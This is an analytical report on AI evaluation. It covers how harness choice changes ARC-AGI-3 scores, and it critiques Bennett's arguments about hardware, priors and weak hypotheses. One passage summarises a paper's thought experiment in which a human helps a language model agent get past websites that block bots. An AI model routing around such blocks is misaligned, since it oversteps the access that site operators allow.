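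The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

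A perfect score means matching the human baseline, not playing optimally. The foundation estimates the fewest actions a player who already understood each game would need to finish it, but does not use this estimate in the score. Two systems that both comfortably beat the baseline on every level get 100%, even if one needs half as many actions as the other.

Unlike Chollet's formula, the test uses the number of actions as a rough substitute for experience and does not measure priors. The private games limit what a system can know in advance, but practice on similar games could still help. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened with the earlier benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 model used the correct numbering of ARC's colours in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned ARC or the numbering in the prompt.

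The score also doesn't account for the cost of computation, so a ranking by something like Goertzel's efficient measure could look very different. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at about $475 per game, while human testers received about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, competitors for the foundation's cash prizes are limited to one graphics processor and nine hours, with no internet connection, so their scores are relative to a machine as well as a set of games.

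### One model, two scores

A language model needs other software, called a *harness*, to play these games. The harness passes the model each new grid, returns its move to the game and determines what it can remember from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

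The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The two runs also used different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers, but the gap remains when the setting is the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
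| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize regards this as surpassing human action efficiency on the benchmark, but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and cover much less than the real world does.

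OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product on the easier games, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support this finding.

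ARC Prize's two tests used different harnesses but the same model, games, set of actions and scoring rule. The results therefore suggest that a score belongs to a model and its harness together, and that "Astra's score" is incomplete without the harness's name. A policy responds to what has happened so far, and the harness controls how much of that reaches the model, so changing the harness can change the policy even though the model stays the same. This report's inference goes a little further than either organisation does. ARC Prize says that the two harnesses answer different questions, and OpenAI says that evaluations rarely measure models in isolation.

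The score also cannot be divided neatly between the model and the harness, because the harness's contribution is not fixed. Switching harnesses adds about 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and about 80 points at low effort. Models can still be compared fairly by using the same harness for each. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a difference that the harness cannot explain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including its own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the 99.9% to the model.

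Which harness gives the fairer test depends on whether memory counts as part of the system. When the benchmark launched, the foundation wanted no special harness, because people can build their own knowledge of a game into one. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a harness from Duke University that raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This is a good reason to exclude software written for particular games, but a weaker objection to the Provider Adapter, whose memory features serve any long task. The human testers also kept their memories from one move to the next, so in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people set the baseline. ARC Prize still believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it now reports both scores.

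## Whether a program can be rated apart from its hardware

ARC Prize's two scores for one model show how much the software around a model can matter. Bennett argues more broadly that no program can be rated on its own, because whatever runs the program also affects what it does. Bennett (2023) calls the opposite view *computational dualism*, after Descartes, who argued in 1637 that the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, mediates between mind and body. In the modern version, software replaces the mind and hardware replaces the body. AI researchers, Bennett writes in his 2025 survey, "have exchanged the pineal gland for a Turing machine". His targets include AIXI, universal intelligence and Chollet's measure.

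### The argument in steps

Bennett divides a trial into three parts. The program is $f_1$. Its interpreter $f_2$ is the hardware, which turns programs into behaviour. The world $f_3$ turns behaviour into 1 for success or 0 for failure, and it includes the people who built the system, since they decide whether it has served its purpose. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A program affects the world only through an interpreter, which turns $f_1$ into the behaviour $f_2(f_1)$.
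2. The world determines whether that behaviour succeeds, so the result is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$.
3. A different interpreter can turn the same program into different behaviour, and so change the result in the same world.
4. The program alone therefore does not determine the result.
5. A claim about how well something performs is objective only if that thing alone determines the performance.
6. Claims about the performance of software alone are therefore not objective.

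The fifth premise is a reconstruction. It supplies the step from "depends on the hardware" to "subjective".

The robot with body A, which can step left or right, illustrates the third premise. Its careful program outputs 1 when the food is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. An output of 1 makes the robot step left and 0 makes it step right, so it always finds the food. If a technician crosses two wires so that 1 makes the robot step right and 0 makes it step left, the same program always fails. A program with the two outputs reversed, which always failed before, now always succeeds. The ranking of the programs has changed, although the programs and the corridor have not.

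The fifth premise is harder to accept. Bennett points out that changing $f_3$ can change the result just as changing $f_2$ can. If a program's rating is subjective because it depends on hardware, a complete robot's rating should be subjective too, because it depends on the robot's surroundings. By that standard, hardly anything smaller than the whole universe has an objective performance. A claim can also state what it depends on. Anyone can check that the careful program finds the food every time in body A with the wires straight, so this claim is objective in the weakest of the three senses distinguished at the start. Russell and Subramanian's score $V(l,M,E)$ already includes what it depends on, since it is a function of the program, the machine and the environment.

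Without the fifth premise, Bennett's first four steps still support the weaker conclusion in his survey, that it is "pointless" to make claims about the result based on $f_1$ alone. That conclusion is enough to show that "the intelligence of this program" is an incomplete description, much as "Astra's score" is incomplete without the name of the harness.

### Putting the interpreter last

Bennett's remedy is to change the order from $f_3(f_2(f_1))$ to $f_2(f_3(f_1))$. The idea comes from *enactivism*, the view that thinking is something a creature does in and with its surroundings. On this view, cognition is part of the environment, not the work of a separate mind that sends instructions into the world through an interpreter.

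The new formula does not work with the definitions above, because $f_3$ takes behaviour rather than programs, and $f_2$ takes programs rather than a 1 or a 0. The symbols therefore need new roles. In one possible reading, $f_1$ is a part of the world like any other, $f_3$ is what the world does with it, and $f_2$ is someone's description of the outcome. In Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example, $f_1$ would be the starting pattern, $f_3$ the rules of Life, and $f_2$ the observer's decision to watch the heart. No device outside the grid runs the pattern, so nobody can change the hardware without changing the world.

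This deals with the crossed wires, which are now part of the world. But an observer who counts live cells across the whole grid may reach a different verdict from one who watches the heart. Bennett accurately describes his approach as moving the problem of interpretation outside the environment, but this does not solve the problem. He represents a point of view by an *abstraction layer*, which *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) compares to a window onto part of the environment. A laptop can provide such a window, as can all or part of a living body, but somebody still has to choose which window to use.

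There is a good case against separating program from interpreter in brains. *The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) argues that human brains and bodies do not run software. Nobody can copy a program out of one brain and run it in another, so there is no obvious $f_1$ to hold constant while $f_2$ changes.

Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, makes a similar complaint about robotics and AI, where he sees a "dualistic shadow" in the habit of contrasting the brain with the body. Some researchers use "physical intelligence" for what the body contributes, which implies that a processor is not physical. Brock points out that the retina already processes images before they reach the rest of the brain, so even the line between sensing and computing is hard to draw. He still describes intelligence as computation, but proposes sorting an agent's processes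 by the kind of computation they perform, such as digital, analogue or mechanical, regardless of whether they happen in the brain.

Digital computers differ because engineers deliberately separate software from hardware. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) explains that they want the same hardware to perform as many different tasks as possible. The division between $f_1$ and $f_2$ in a laptop is therefore engineered, and treating it as real is not a philosophical mistake. Bennett can still dispute how much this division guarantees.

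### What the reference machine has to do with hardware

Bennett argues that a software agent's performance is subjective because the hardware interprets the agent. He cites Leike and Hutter's theorems in support, and says Leike showed that any claim about AIXI's performance is "entirely subjective". Leike and Hutter use the phrase more narrowly, for universal intelligence and the associated notion of optimality. Some claims about AIXI hold for any reference machine. For example, AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only the next reward.

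The larger difficulty is that Leike and Hutter's reference machine runs programs that describe environments, and is separate from the agent's hardware. It takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts, but it does not run the agent, whose policy need not be computable. In the formula for universal intelligence, the reference machine determines the weight $w_\mu$ of each environment $\mu$, while the agent's hardware affects the values $V_\mu^\pi$ because it determines which actions reach the world. AIXI also uses a reference machine to form its beliefs, but that machine is part of the agent's definition, so two computers that correctly ran the same AIXI, if any could, would take the same actions.

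The corridor shows the difference. Suppose the robot with body A has a program that always outputs "right", and nobody knows which end holds the food. One code for describing the corridor gives "food on the right" a weight of 2/3 and "food on the left" a weight of 1/3. Another code swaps the weights. The program then scores as follows:

| | Code favours right | Code favours left |
|---|---|---|
| Wires straight | 0.67 | 0.33 |
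| Wires crossed | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Changing the code has the same effect on the score as crossing the wires, but it doesn't change where the robot goes. The choice of code would still matter if every agent had the same faultless computer, and having every researcher use the same code would not remove the effect of a wiring fault.

To get from Leike and Hutter's theorems to hardware, Bennett needs a further premise. One candidate is that any hardware between a policy and the world can count as part of the environment. Let $h$ be a piece of hardware that translates each action, such as the crossed wires. Running $\pi$ through $h$ in a world $\mu$ gives the same result as running $\pi$ directly in a modified world $\mu_h$ that has the translation built in. Therefore

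$$\sum_\mu w_\mu V_\mu^{h(\pi)}=\sum_\mu w_\mu V_{\mu_h}^{\pi}.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary score for $\pi$, except that each world's weight has moved to its modified version. Every change of wiring therefore has the same effect as some change of weights, which is why the bottom row of the table is the top row reversed. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior makes every policy optimal by using keys that flip an agent's actions before they reach the environment, so the agent is in effect uncertain about how its motors are wired.

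The converse does not hold. A code that favoured the right by nine to one would raise the program's score to 0.90, but under the original code no rewiring can raise it above 0.67. Rewiring only moves existing weights from one world to another, whereas Leike and Hutter's proofs depend on being able to put nearly all the weight on a single world. Hardware that overrides the program can make any program do well or badly, but no theorem about reference machines is needed to show that.

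Bennett's survey describes complexity as "a property of how a body interprets information", which suggests another premise, that the body determines which hypotheses are simple for an agent. If so, a new body brings a new prior, and a bad body could leave the agent with a dogmatic one. The premise is plausible for an agent that tries hypotheses in order of their length in its own machine's code, but a programmer can add an interpreter so that the agent measures length in another language. The premise is therefore true of some designs but not of hardware in general. Bennett's first four steps don't need it, and the crossed wires support them better than Leike and Hutter's theorems do.

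### If everyone uses the same hardware

One reply to Bennett is that standard hardware makes $f_2$ a constant. If every program runs on the same machine, any difference in their results must come from the programs. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes how computer designers approximate this. A processor's *instruction set* is the list of operations it offers to software. Programs written for an instruction set run correctly on any processor that implements those operations as specified, whatever the circuits underneath.

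*How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025) comes closest to an answer. It describes hardware as one layer in a stack, in which hardware interprets software, physics interprets hardware, and nobody can know where the stack ends. The contract therefore holds only while the layers below work properly, and they fail in Wyeth's robot when radiation flips bits in its memory. So $f_2$ is never perfectly constant, but a comparison between two programs on the same working laptop could still be objective.

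A better objection is that the contract covers what a program computes but not how quickly. In Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, a slightly faster processor can change which program is best, even if both processors would eventually give the same answers. An instruction set also doesn't cover cameras and wheels. And a constant $f_2$ can still be a poor choice. In body B, which can only step right, every program finds the food half the time, so a laboratory that used B as its standard robot would conclude that all programs for the corridor are equally good. Standard hardware allows a fair comparison on that hardware, but extending the ranking to other machines requires a reason to think it will stay the same.

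### The same computation on another machine

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* responds to the objection that computers have bodies too. It argues that their physical form does not influence their computations, since someone can swap one computer for another and get the same result. The paper accepts that an agent needs some hardware but considers the agent itself independent of it, because the agent's behaviour comes from its internal logic.

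However, with the wires crossed, the careful program still performs the same computation and outputs 1 when the food is on the left, but the robot goes right. Bennett describes hardware as interpreting in both directions, the environment for the software and the software for the environment. A defender of the paper could reasonably say that crossed wires are a fault and that only correct interpreters should count, but this presupposes a rule that 1 means "left", which the program's code doesn't contain. Anyone who rates the program together with that rule is also rating part of $f_2$.

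Running a program on a different computer can also change how long the work takes. Brock notes that different kinds of computing have the same power in principle, but some problems are much easier to solve in one than in another. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* sets this difficulty aside by assuming abundant computation and energy in its main thought experiment, in which a language model on a server has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The model browses the internet, writes its own tools, and looks for work such as fixing code. A cooperative human follows its instructions, transferring money and getting it past websites that block bots.

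Without that assumption, the same program would miss the deadline on a slow enough server. The program also depends on the human as a robot depends on its wheels, and without this help it might never get paid. The thought experiment supports the paper's claim that an intelligent agent doesn't need a physical body of its own in the usual sense, but it doesn't support the idea that the program alone determines success.

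For some tasks, though, the hardware hardly matters. Suppose a program has to prove a theorem with no deadline, and an automatic checker accepts proofs in one standard notation. Any computer that has enough memory and runs the program correctly will get the same result. A rating based on such tasks applies to the program on all of these computers, so Bennett's word "pointless" is too strong here. The tasks included in a rating partly determine how much it depends on hardware.

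*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* draws the opposite conclusion about AI from the separation of software and hardware. It holds that this separation confines algorithms to a realm of symbols, isolated from the physical details of the machine, and that artificial "agents" are not proper agents. Both papers start from the fact that one program can run on many machines, but this one concludes that the program is cut off from the physical world, while the other concludes that intelligence is free of the body.

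### The body as part of the environment

A third reply is to treat everything except the policy, including the hardware $f_2$, as part of the environment. Bennett's survey compares this hardware to a body. Universal intelligence already works this way. Its environments include every computable combination of a body and a world that accepts the agent's actions, so the quirks of any one body matter little unless that body gets a large weight.

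But the average now needs weights on bodies as well as worlds, and the reference machine supplies these weights. If it gives straight and crossed wires the same weight and the robot has only one attempt, the careful program and the same program with its outputs reversed both score 50%. Even when a robot's wires are known to be straight, a program gets no credit for suiting them.

One could avoid this by fixing the body and averaging only over worlds. Let $\mu_b$ be the environment that a policy meets when it acts in the world $\mu$ through the body $b$. The body-restricted measure is

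$$\Upsilon_b(\pi)=\sum_\mu w_\mu V_{\mu_b}^{\pi}.$$

None of these authors proposes this measure, but Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines universal intelligence for any class of environments and any prior. The worlds an agent can meet through $b$ form such a class. With this class, the measure no longer penalises a program for failing to make moves its body cannot make. One might hope that it also settles which policy is best without a choice of prior.

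It does not, and the proof adapts an argument Leike and Hutter use for the unrestricted measure. Suppose the body transmits at least two distinguishable actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and can deliver a reward of 1 or 0 on each turn. Let $\pi$ be any policy whose first action is $\alpha$.

1. Define a world $\nu$ in which starting with $\alpha$ brings a reward of 0 forever, and starting with any other action brings a reward of 1 forever. The body can transmit the difference between the actions and deliver both rewards, so the agent can meet this world through $b$.
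2. Give $\nu$ a weight of 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 among all the worlds in their original proportions. Every world still has some positive weight.
3. The policy $\pi$ earns 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 anywhere else, so its score is at most $0.99\times0+0.01\times1=0.01$.
4. A policy that starts with $\beta$ earns 1 in $\nu$ and at least 0 anywhere else, so its score is at least $0.99\times1+0.01\times0=0.99$.

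The policy $\pi$ could be the one that was best under the original weights. Exchanging $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the definition of $\nu$ puts $\pi$ back ahead of its rival. If two policies differ only later on, the environment must first lead them to the point where their actions differ, as the buddy environments do in Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality.

The rewards do not have to be extreme. If the body can only deliver rewards between 0.2 and 0.7, the same weights give $\pi$ at most 0.205 and its rival at least 0.695. More generally, if the lowest and highest rewards are $r_-$ and $r_+$ and the world $\nu$ has a weight of $1-\varepsilon$, the rival leads by at least

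$$(1-2\varepsilon)(r_+-r_-).$$

Any weight above one half is therefore enough to put the rival ahead.

$\nu$ is realistic. An experimenter could build a box with two levers that feeds an animal for the rest of its life or never feeds it, depending on which lever it presses first. It seems unreasonable to assume in advance, with 99% confidence, that a particular lever is the bad one. But the formula cannot rule out that assumption, so a researcher has to, preferably with evidence about where the agent will actually be.

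Fixing the body leaves the researcher fewer possible worlds to weight. Suppose an agent makes a single move, and each available move has a reward of either 0 or 1. With four moves there are $2^4=16$ possible worlds. With two moves, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, there are only four: both moves are rewarded, neither is, only $\alpha$ is, or only $\beta$ is. Every policy scores the same in each of the first two worlds, so the ranking depends entirely on whether the prior gives more weight to "only $\alpha$" or "only $\beta$". The researcher still has to make that choice, because the body doesn't determine it.

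If the body transmits only one action, as body B does, or if the reward never varies, all policies tie under every prior. The choice of prior doesn't affect the ranking in these cases, but only because no policy ranks above another.

Bennett would probably not accept $\Upsilon_b$ as a solution, because it still separates a policy from the world that runs it. But his own theory also needs weights on tasks, and he gives every task the same weight, arguing that the environment does not favor any goal over another.

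### The case for leaving the body out

Legg and Hutter wanted a concept of intelligence that applies to all kinds of systems, so it could not require hands or eyes. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 defend this aim in different ways.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies across any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. The definition does not specify what the system is made of. Bakshi points out that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence available for study, so researchers have to separate what any general intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. He thinks the evidence does not justify claiming that general intelligence requires a body.

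Bakshi also uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that the things one science studies can take many forms at a lower level of description. Money, for instance, can be coins or database entries, so a list of metals would be a poor definition of it. If intelligence is similar, a list of bodies would be a poor definition too. This is a good argument against naming a body in the definition. But by allowing "enough" time, Bakshi leaves out much of what distinguishes one machine from another in practice.

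*NeuroAI and Beyond* draws the opposite conclusion, suggesting that a body may be what turns simulated general intelligence into actual general intelligence. It observes that every agreed case of an intelligent agent has a body, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with that of humans. Bakshi's caution applies here, because these animals have many other things in common. They all need oxygen, for example, but few people would make that a condition of intelligence.

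*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* reduces intelligence to motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, and argues that each is possible without a body. It treats survival, which some theorists consider an essential drive for intelligence, as just one difficult, long-lasting goal that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could replace. The paper claims only that intelligence without a body is possible in principle. It concedes that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire an intuitive grasp of physics.

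A general definition of intelligence is compatible with the view that bodies matter a great deal to human beings. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* lists embodiment, along with language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness, as an ingredient of the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories. Its general notion of intelligence still doesn't depend on any particular embodiment. Laydevant and colleagues take a similar position from an engineering perspective. They reject the idea that brains run software, but they want neuroscience to look for principles of intelligence that don't depend on the brain's physics, so that engineers can adapt them to other hardware.

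These are good reasons not to build a particular body into the definition of intelligence, but they don't show that a program can be rated apart from its hardware. Fuel economy is defined without reference to a particular engine, but every fuel economy figure is for a car with a particular engine. Bennett's definition is general in the same way, because it applies one rule to every body.

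## The best policy within a fixed vocabulary

For every body, Bennett's rule is to choose the policy that rules out least among those that fit everything that has worked so far. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, offers a proof that this policy is the most likely to succeed at a larger task, assuming all tasks are equally probable. If the proof is correct, each body has a best way to learn that does not require a reference machine.

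### States, facts and statements

Bennett starts from a set of *states*, the ways the world can be, and assumes nothing about what is inside a state. A *declarative program* is a set of states. It is true in the states it contains and false in the rest, so "the lamp is on" corresponds to the set of all states in which the lamp is on. A declarative program doesn't compute anything, so "fact" is a better everyday word for it.

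A body is a finite *vocabulary* $v$ of such facts. A *statement* is a set of facts from $v$ that can all be true at once, and the set of all statements is

$$L_v=\{\,l\subseteq v:\textstyle\bigcap l\neq\emptyset\,\}.$$

The condition on the right means that at least one state belongs to every fact in the statement.

In an invented example, a world has five states and contains a panel with five lights, $p$, $q$, $r$, $a$ and $s$. The facts are $p=\{1,2\}$, $q=\{1,3\}$, $r=\{4\}$, $a=\{1,2,3,4\}$ and $s=\{2\}$.

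| State | Lights that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | p, q, a |
| 2 | p, a, s |
| 3 | q, a |
| 4 | r, a |
| 5 | none |

A statement lists some lights that are on and leaves the others open. $\{p,q\}$ is a statement because both lights are on in state 1, but $\{q,s\}$ is not, because no state has both on. The panel has fourteen statements: five single lights, six pairs, two triples and the empty statement, which leaves every light open.

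A *completion* of a statement is any statement that contains it, including the statement itself. The completions of $\{p,q\}$ are $\{p,q\}$ and $\{p,q,a\}$. The *extension* of a statement $x$, written $E_x$, is the set of all its completions.

### Tasks, correct policies and weakness

A *task* consists of a set of inputs $I$ and a set of correct outputs $O$. Each input is a statement, usually an incomplete description of a situation, and the available outputs are the completions of the inputs. In Bennett's chess example, an input is a position and an output is a sequence of moves from that position. An output is correct if the chosen player wins, so the goal is part of the task.

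Suppose the panel's inputs are $\{p,q\}$ and $\{r\}$, and the available outputs are $\{p,q\}$, $\{p,q,a\}$, $\{r\}$ and $\{r,a\}$. Let only $\{p,q,a\}$ be correct. The input $\{r\}$ then has no correct output, and Bennett's definition permits this.

A *policy* $\pi$ is also a statement, and it allows exactly the outputs that contain it. It is *correct* for a task if

$$E_I\cap E_\pi=O,$$

where $E_I$ is the set of available outputs. A correct policy must allow every correct output and no incorrect one. The policy $\{a\}$ is too permissive because it also allows $\{r,a\}$, and $\{p\}$ is too permissive because it allows $\{p,q\}$. Three policies pass the test. The *weakness* of a policy is the number of statements in its extension.

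| Correct policy | Its extension | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| {p,a} | {p,a}, {p,q,a}, {p,a,s} | 3 |
| {q,a} | {q,a}, {p,q,a} | 2 |
| {p,q,a} | {p,q,a} | 1 |

All three allow the same outputs for the known inputs, and they differ only in what they allow elsewhere.

*Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) presents an earlier version of the theory and explains weakness with two descriptions of chess. One is a list of every possible game, with each entry applying to a single game. The other is the rules, which apply to all of them. The rules are the weaker description, and Bennett would call someone who had memorised the games without learning the rules a mimic.

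Weakness is different from brevity, since a short sentence such as "All things are blue crabs" can rule out almost everything, and a long one may rule out nothing. Bennett advises that explanations should be "no more specific than necessary", a principle he suggests naming "Bennett's Razor".

### The claim that the weakest policy generalises best

A learner usually knows only examples of the task it will face. Bennett calls the examples a *child* task and the full task its *parent*, which has more inputs and at least the same correct outputs. A policy *generalises* if it is correct for both. The learner can work out which policies are correct for the child, but it does not know the parent.

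Bennett gives every task the same probability and concludes that a policy $h$ which is correct for the child generalises with probability

$$\frac{2^{|\overline{E_I}\cap E_h|}}{2^{|\overline{E_I}|}}.$$

Here $\overline{E_I}$ is the set of new statements, meaning those that were not available outputs in the child task. The panel has ten such statements. The policy $\{p,a\}$ allows two of them, $\{p,a\}$ and $\{p,a,s\}$, while $\{q,a\}$ allows one and $\{p,q,a\}$ allows none. Their probabilities of generalising are therefore 4/1024, 2/1024 and 1/1024, so $\{p,a\}$ is twice as likely to generalise as $\{q,a\}$.

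Since a vocabulary is finite, a computer can in principle calculate weakness exactly, which is impossible for Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett warns in a 2022 paper that the computation is still very demanding without assumptions suited to the domain.

For a learner with no examples, Bennett's 2023 paper gives each statement the probability $2^{|E_h|}/2^{|L_v|}$. It claims that these probabilities sum to one over mutually exclusive statements, meaning statements none of which contains another. On the panel, the five single lights are mutually exclusive, but their probabilities add up to about 1.4%. So the numbers don't form a probability distribution, though they still work as scores for ranking policies.

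### The proof

The fullest version of the proof is in the supplement to Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), *Why Is Anything Conscious?*. It corrects the version of 2023, in which, as Nora Belrose pointed out to Bennett, he had miscounted the tasks. The main steps are as follows:

1. For each policy $h$ that is correct for the child, take the largest task whose correct outputs are exactly the statements in $E_h$. This is the *policy task* of $h$.
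2. The unknown parent is the policy task of one of these policies, or a child of one.
3. A policy that is correct for a task is also correct for that task's children, so the learner should choose the policy whose policy task has the most children.
4. All the correct policies allow the same outputs for the known inputs, so a weaker policy must allow more new statements.
5. If a policy allows $n$ new statements, it generalises to $2^n$ parents, one for each subset of those statements. Tasks with the same correct outputs count as one.
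6. The weakest policy therefore generalises to the most parents.

Step 4 is right, and the panel illustrates it. The weaknesses are 3, 2 and 1 because they count one known correct output plus two, one and no new statements, respectively.

Step 3 does not follow from the definitions. The input $\{a,s\}$ has two completions, $\{a,s\}$ and $\{p,a,s\}$. If we add this input to the panel's inputs, either, both or neither of the completions could be correct in the larger task. The policy $\{p,a\}$ allows only $\{p,a,s\}$, and $\{q,a\}$ allows neither.

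| Correct completions of {a,s} | Policy {p,a} | Policy {q,a} |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Allows a wrong output | Correct |
| {a,s} only | Misses the right output and allows a wrong one | Misses the right output |
| {p,a,s} only | Correct | Misses the right output |
| Both | Misses one right output | Misses both right outputs |

Each policy is correct in one case out of four. Bennett's count for $\{p,a\}$ is two, because it includes the case in the top row. In that case, the larger task is a child of the policy task of $\{p,a\}$ because it has fewer inputs and fewer correct outputs, but $\{p,a\}$ is not a correct policy for it. The formula counts the tasks whose correct outputs a policy covers, even if the policy also allows wrong outputs.

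The three policies also tie across all the parents. For any given set of inputs, a policy is correct for exactly one choice of correct outputs, which is the set of available outputs it allows. Each of the panel's twelve other statements can become an input or not, which makes 4,096 possible sets of inputs, including the original set. Each policy is therefore correct for 4,096 tasks, one per set of inputs. This argument doesn't depend on the panel, so by Bennett's definition of a correct policy, every policy that fits the examples is equally likely to generalise if all tasks are equally probable.

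The proof also assumes that at least one policy is correct for both child and parent. This assumption doesn't break the tie, because it excludes only tasks on which every candidate fails.

The corrected proof counts tasks with the same correct outputs as one task. This breaks the tie, but the formula still gives the wrong count. The policy $\{p,a\}$ now fits three sets of correct outputs, $\{q,a\}$ fits two and $\{p,q,a\}$ fits one. The formula gives four for $\{p,a\}$ because it includes a set that contains $\{p,a\}$ but not $\{p,a,s\}$. The policy cannot be correct for that set, because any input that makes $\{p,a\}$ available also makes $\{p,a,s\}$ available, and the policy allows both.

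In other vocabularies, this way of counting can favour a stronger policy. Suppose the policies $\{x\}$ and $\{y\}$ are both correct for a task whose inputs are $\{x,y\}$ and $\{r\}$ and whose only correct output is $\{x,y\}$. Besides $y$, the fact $x$ can hold with any one of five other facts, but not with two of them at once. Besides $x$, the fact $y$ can hold with any subset of three others. Then $\{y\}$ has a weakness of 9 and $\{x\}$ only 7, yet $\{x\}$ fits 33 sets of correct outputs and $\{y\}$ only 20. Step 5 assumes that any subset of the new statements can be a policy's new correct outputs, which is rarely true.

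Bennett also argues that weakness is *necessary*. A policy whose extension is smaller than the parent's set of correct outputs cannot allow them all, and the weakest policy is the least likely to have too small an extension. That is true, but a large enough extension does not make a policy correct. The empty statement allows every output, so its extension is never too small. Bennett recommends it to a learner with no information because he holds that it is best to assume nothing. But by his definition of correctness, it succeeds only at tasks in which every available output is correct.

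### When wrong outputs count

The best of the panel's policies depends on which mistakes matter. The table gives the relative number of cases in which each policy succeeds when any set of the ten new statements may be correct.

| Requirement | {p,a} | {q,a} | {p,q,a} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every correct new output | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Allow no wrong new output | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only missed outputs matter, the weakest policy is best. If only wrong permissions matter, the strongest is best, by the same margin.

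The equal odds hide how much the result depends on the share of outputs that are correct. Suppose all $n$ new statements become available and each is correct with probability $\theta$, independently of the others. A policy that allows $k$ of them gets all of them right with probability

$$\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

Each further statement that a policy allows multiplies this figure by $\theta/(1-\theta)$. When two thirds of the new outputs are correct, $\{p,a\}$ is twice as likely to be right as $\{q,a\}$, which happens to be Bennett's ratio. When one third are correct, $\{p,a\}$ is half as likely to be right. Questions with a single right answer and many wrong ones are like the second case, so a learner facing them should prefer strong policies unless it knows more about how the answers depend on one another.

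One reasonable restriction does favour weaker policies. Suppose every new input has at least one correct output, as it would if someone had to be able to complete the task. A policy then fails if it allows no output for some new input. $\{p,a\}$ allows an output for eleven of the panel's twelve other statements, while $\{q,a\}$ and $\{p,q,a\}$ do so for only seven, so $\{p,a\}$ is sixteen times as likely to generalise as either of them. The result depends on the number of statements for which a policy allows some output, which in general is its weakness multiplied by $2^{|h|}$, where $|h|$ is the number of facts in the policy. This is why $\{q,a\}$ only ties with $\{p,q,a\}$ despite being weaker, and why the longer of two equally weak policies does better.

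Bennett prefers weak hypotheses because a less specific statement contradicts fewer possibilities. This is a sound argument about truth, but a statement that is more likely to be true can be less useful. "Someone in the office will win the raffle" is more likely to be true than "Anna will win", but it doesn't identify the winner. Coverage is a good score for a hypothesis that only has to be consistent with future observations, but a policy must also steer the learner away from wrong outputs, as Bennett's definition of correctness requires.

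### The no-free-lunch theorems

Chollet used the No Free Lunch theorem to argue against measuring intelligence over all possible problems. In the version for learning from examples, if every way of labelling the unseen cases is equally likely, all learners make the same number of errors on those cases on average. Bennett also gives all tasks the same weight, yet he identifies a best policy.

The two results differ in which errors are counted. The theorem applies to scores that give equal weight to allowing an incorrect statement (an error of permission) and forbidding a correct one (an error of omission). On the panel, if every set of the ten new statements is equally likely to be the correct one, a policy is wrong about each statement half the time, whether it allows or forbids it. Every policy therefore averages five errors. A weaker policy makes more errors of permission and fewer of omission,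 so Bennett's formula gives a best policy only because it excludes errors of permission.

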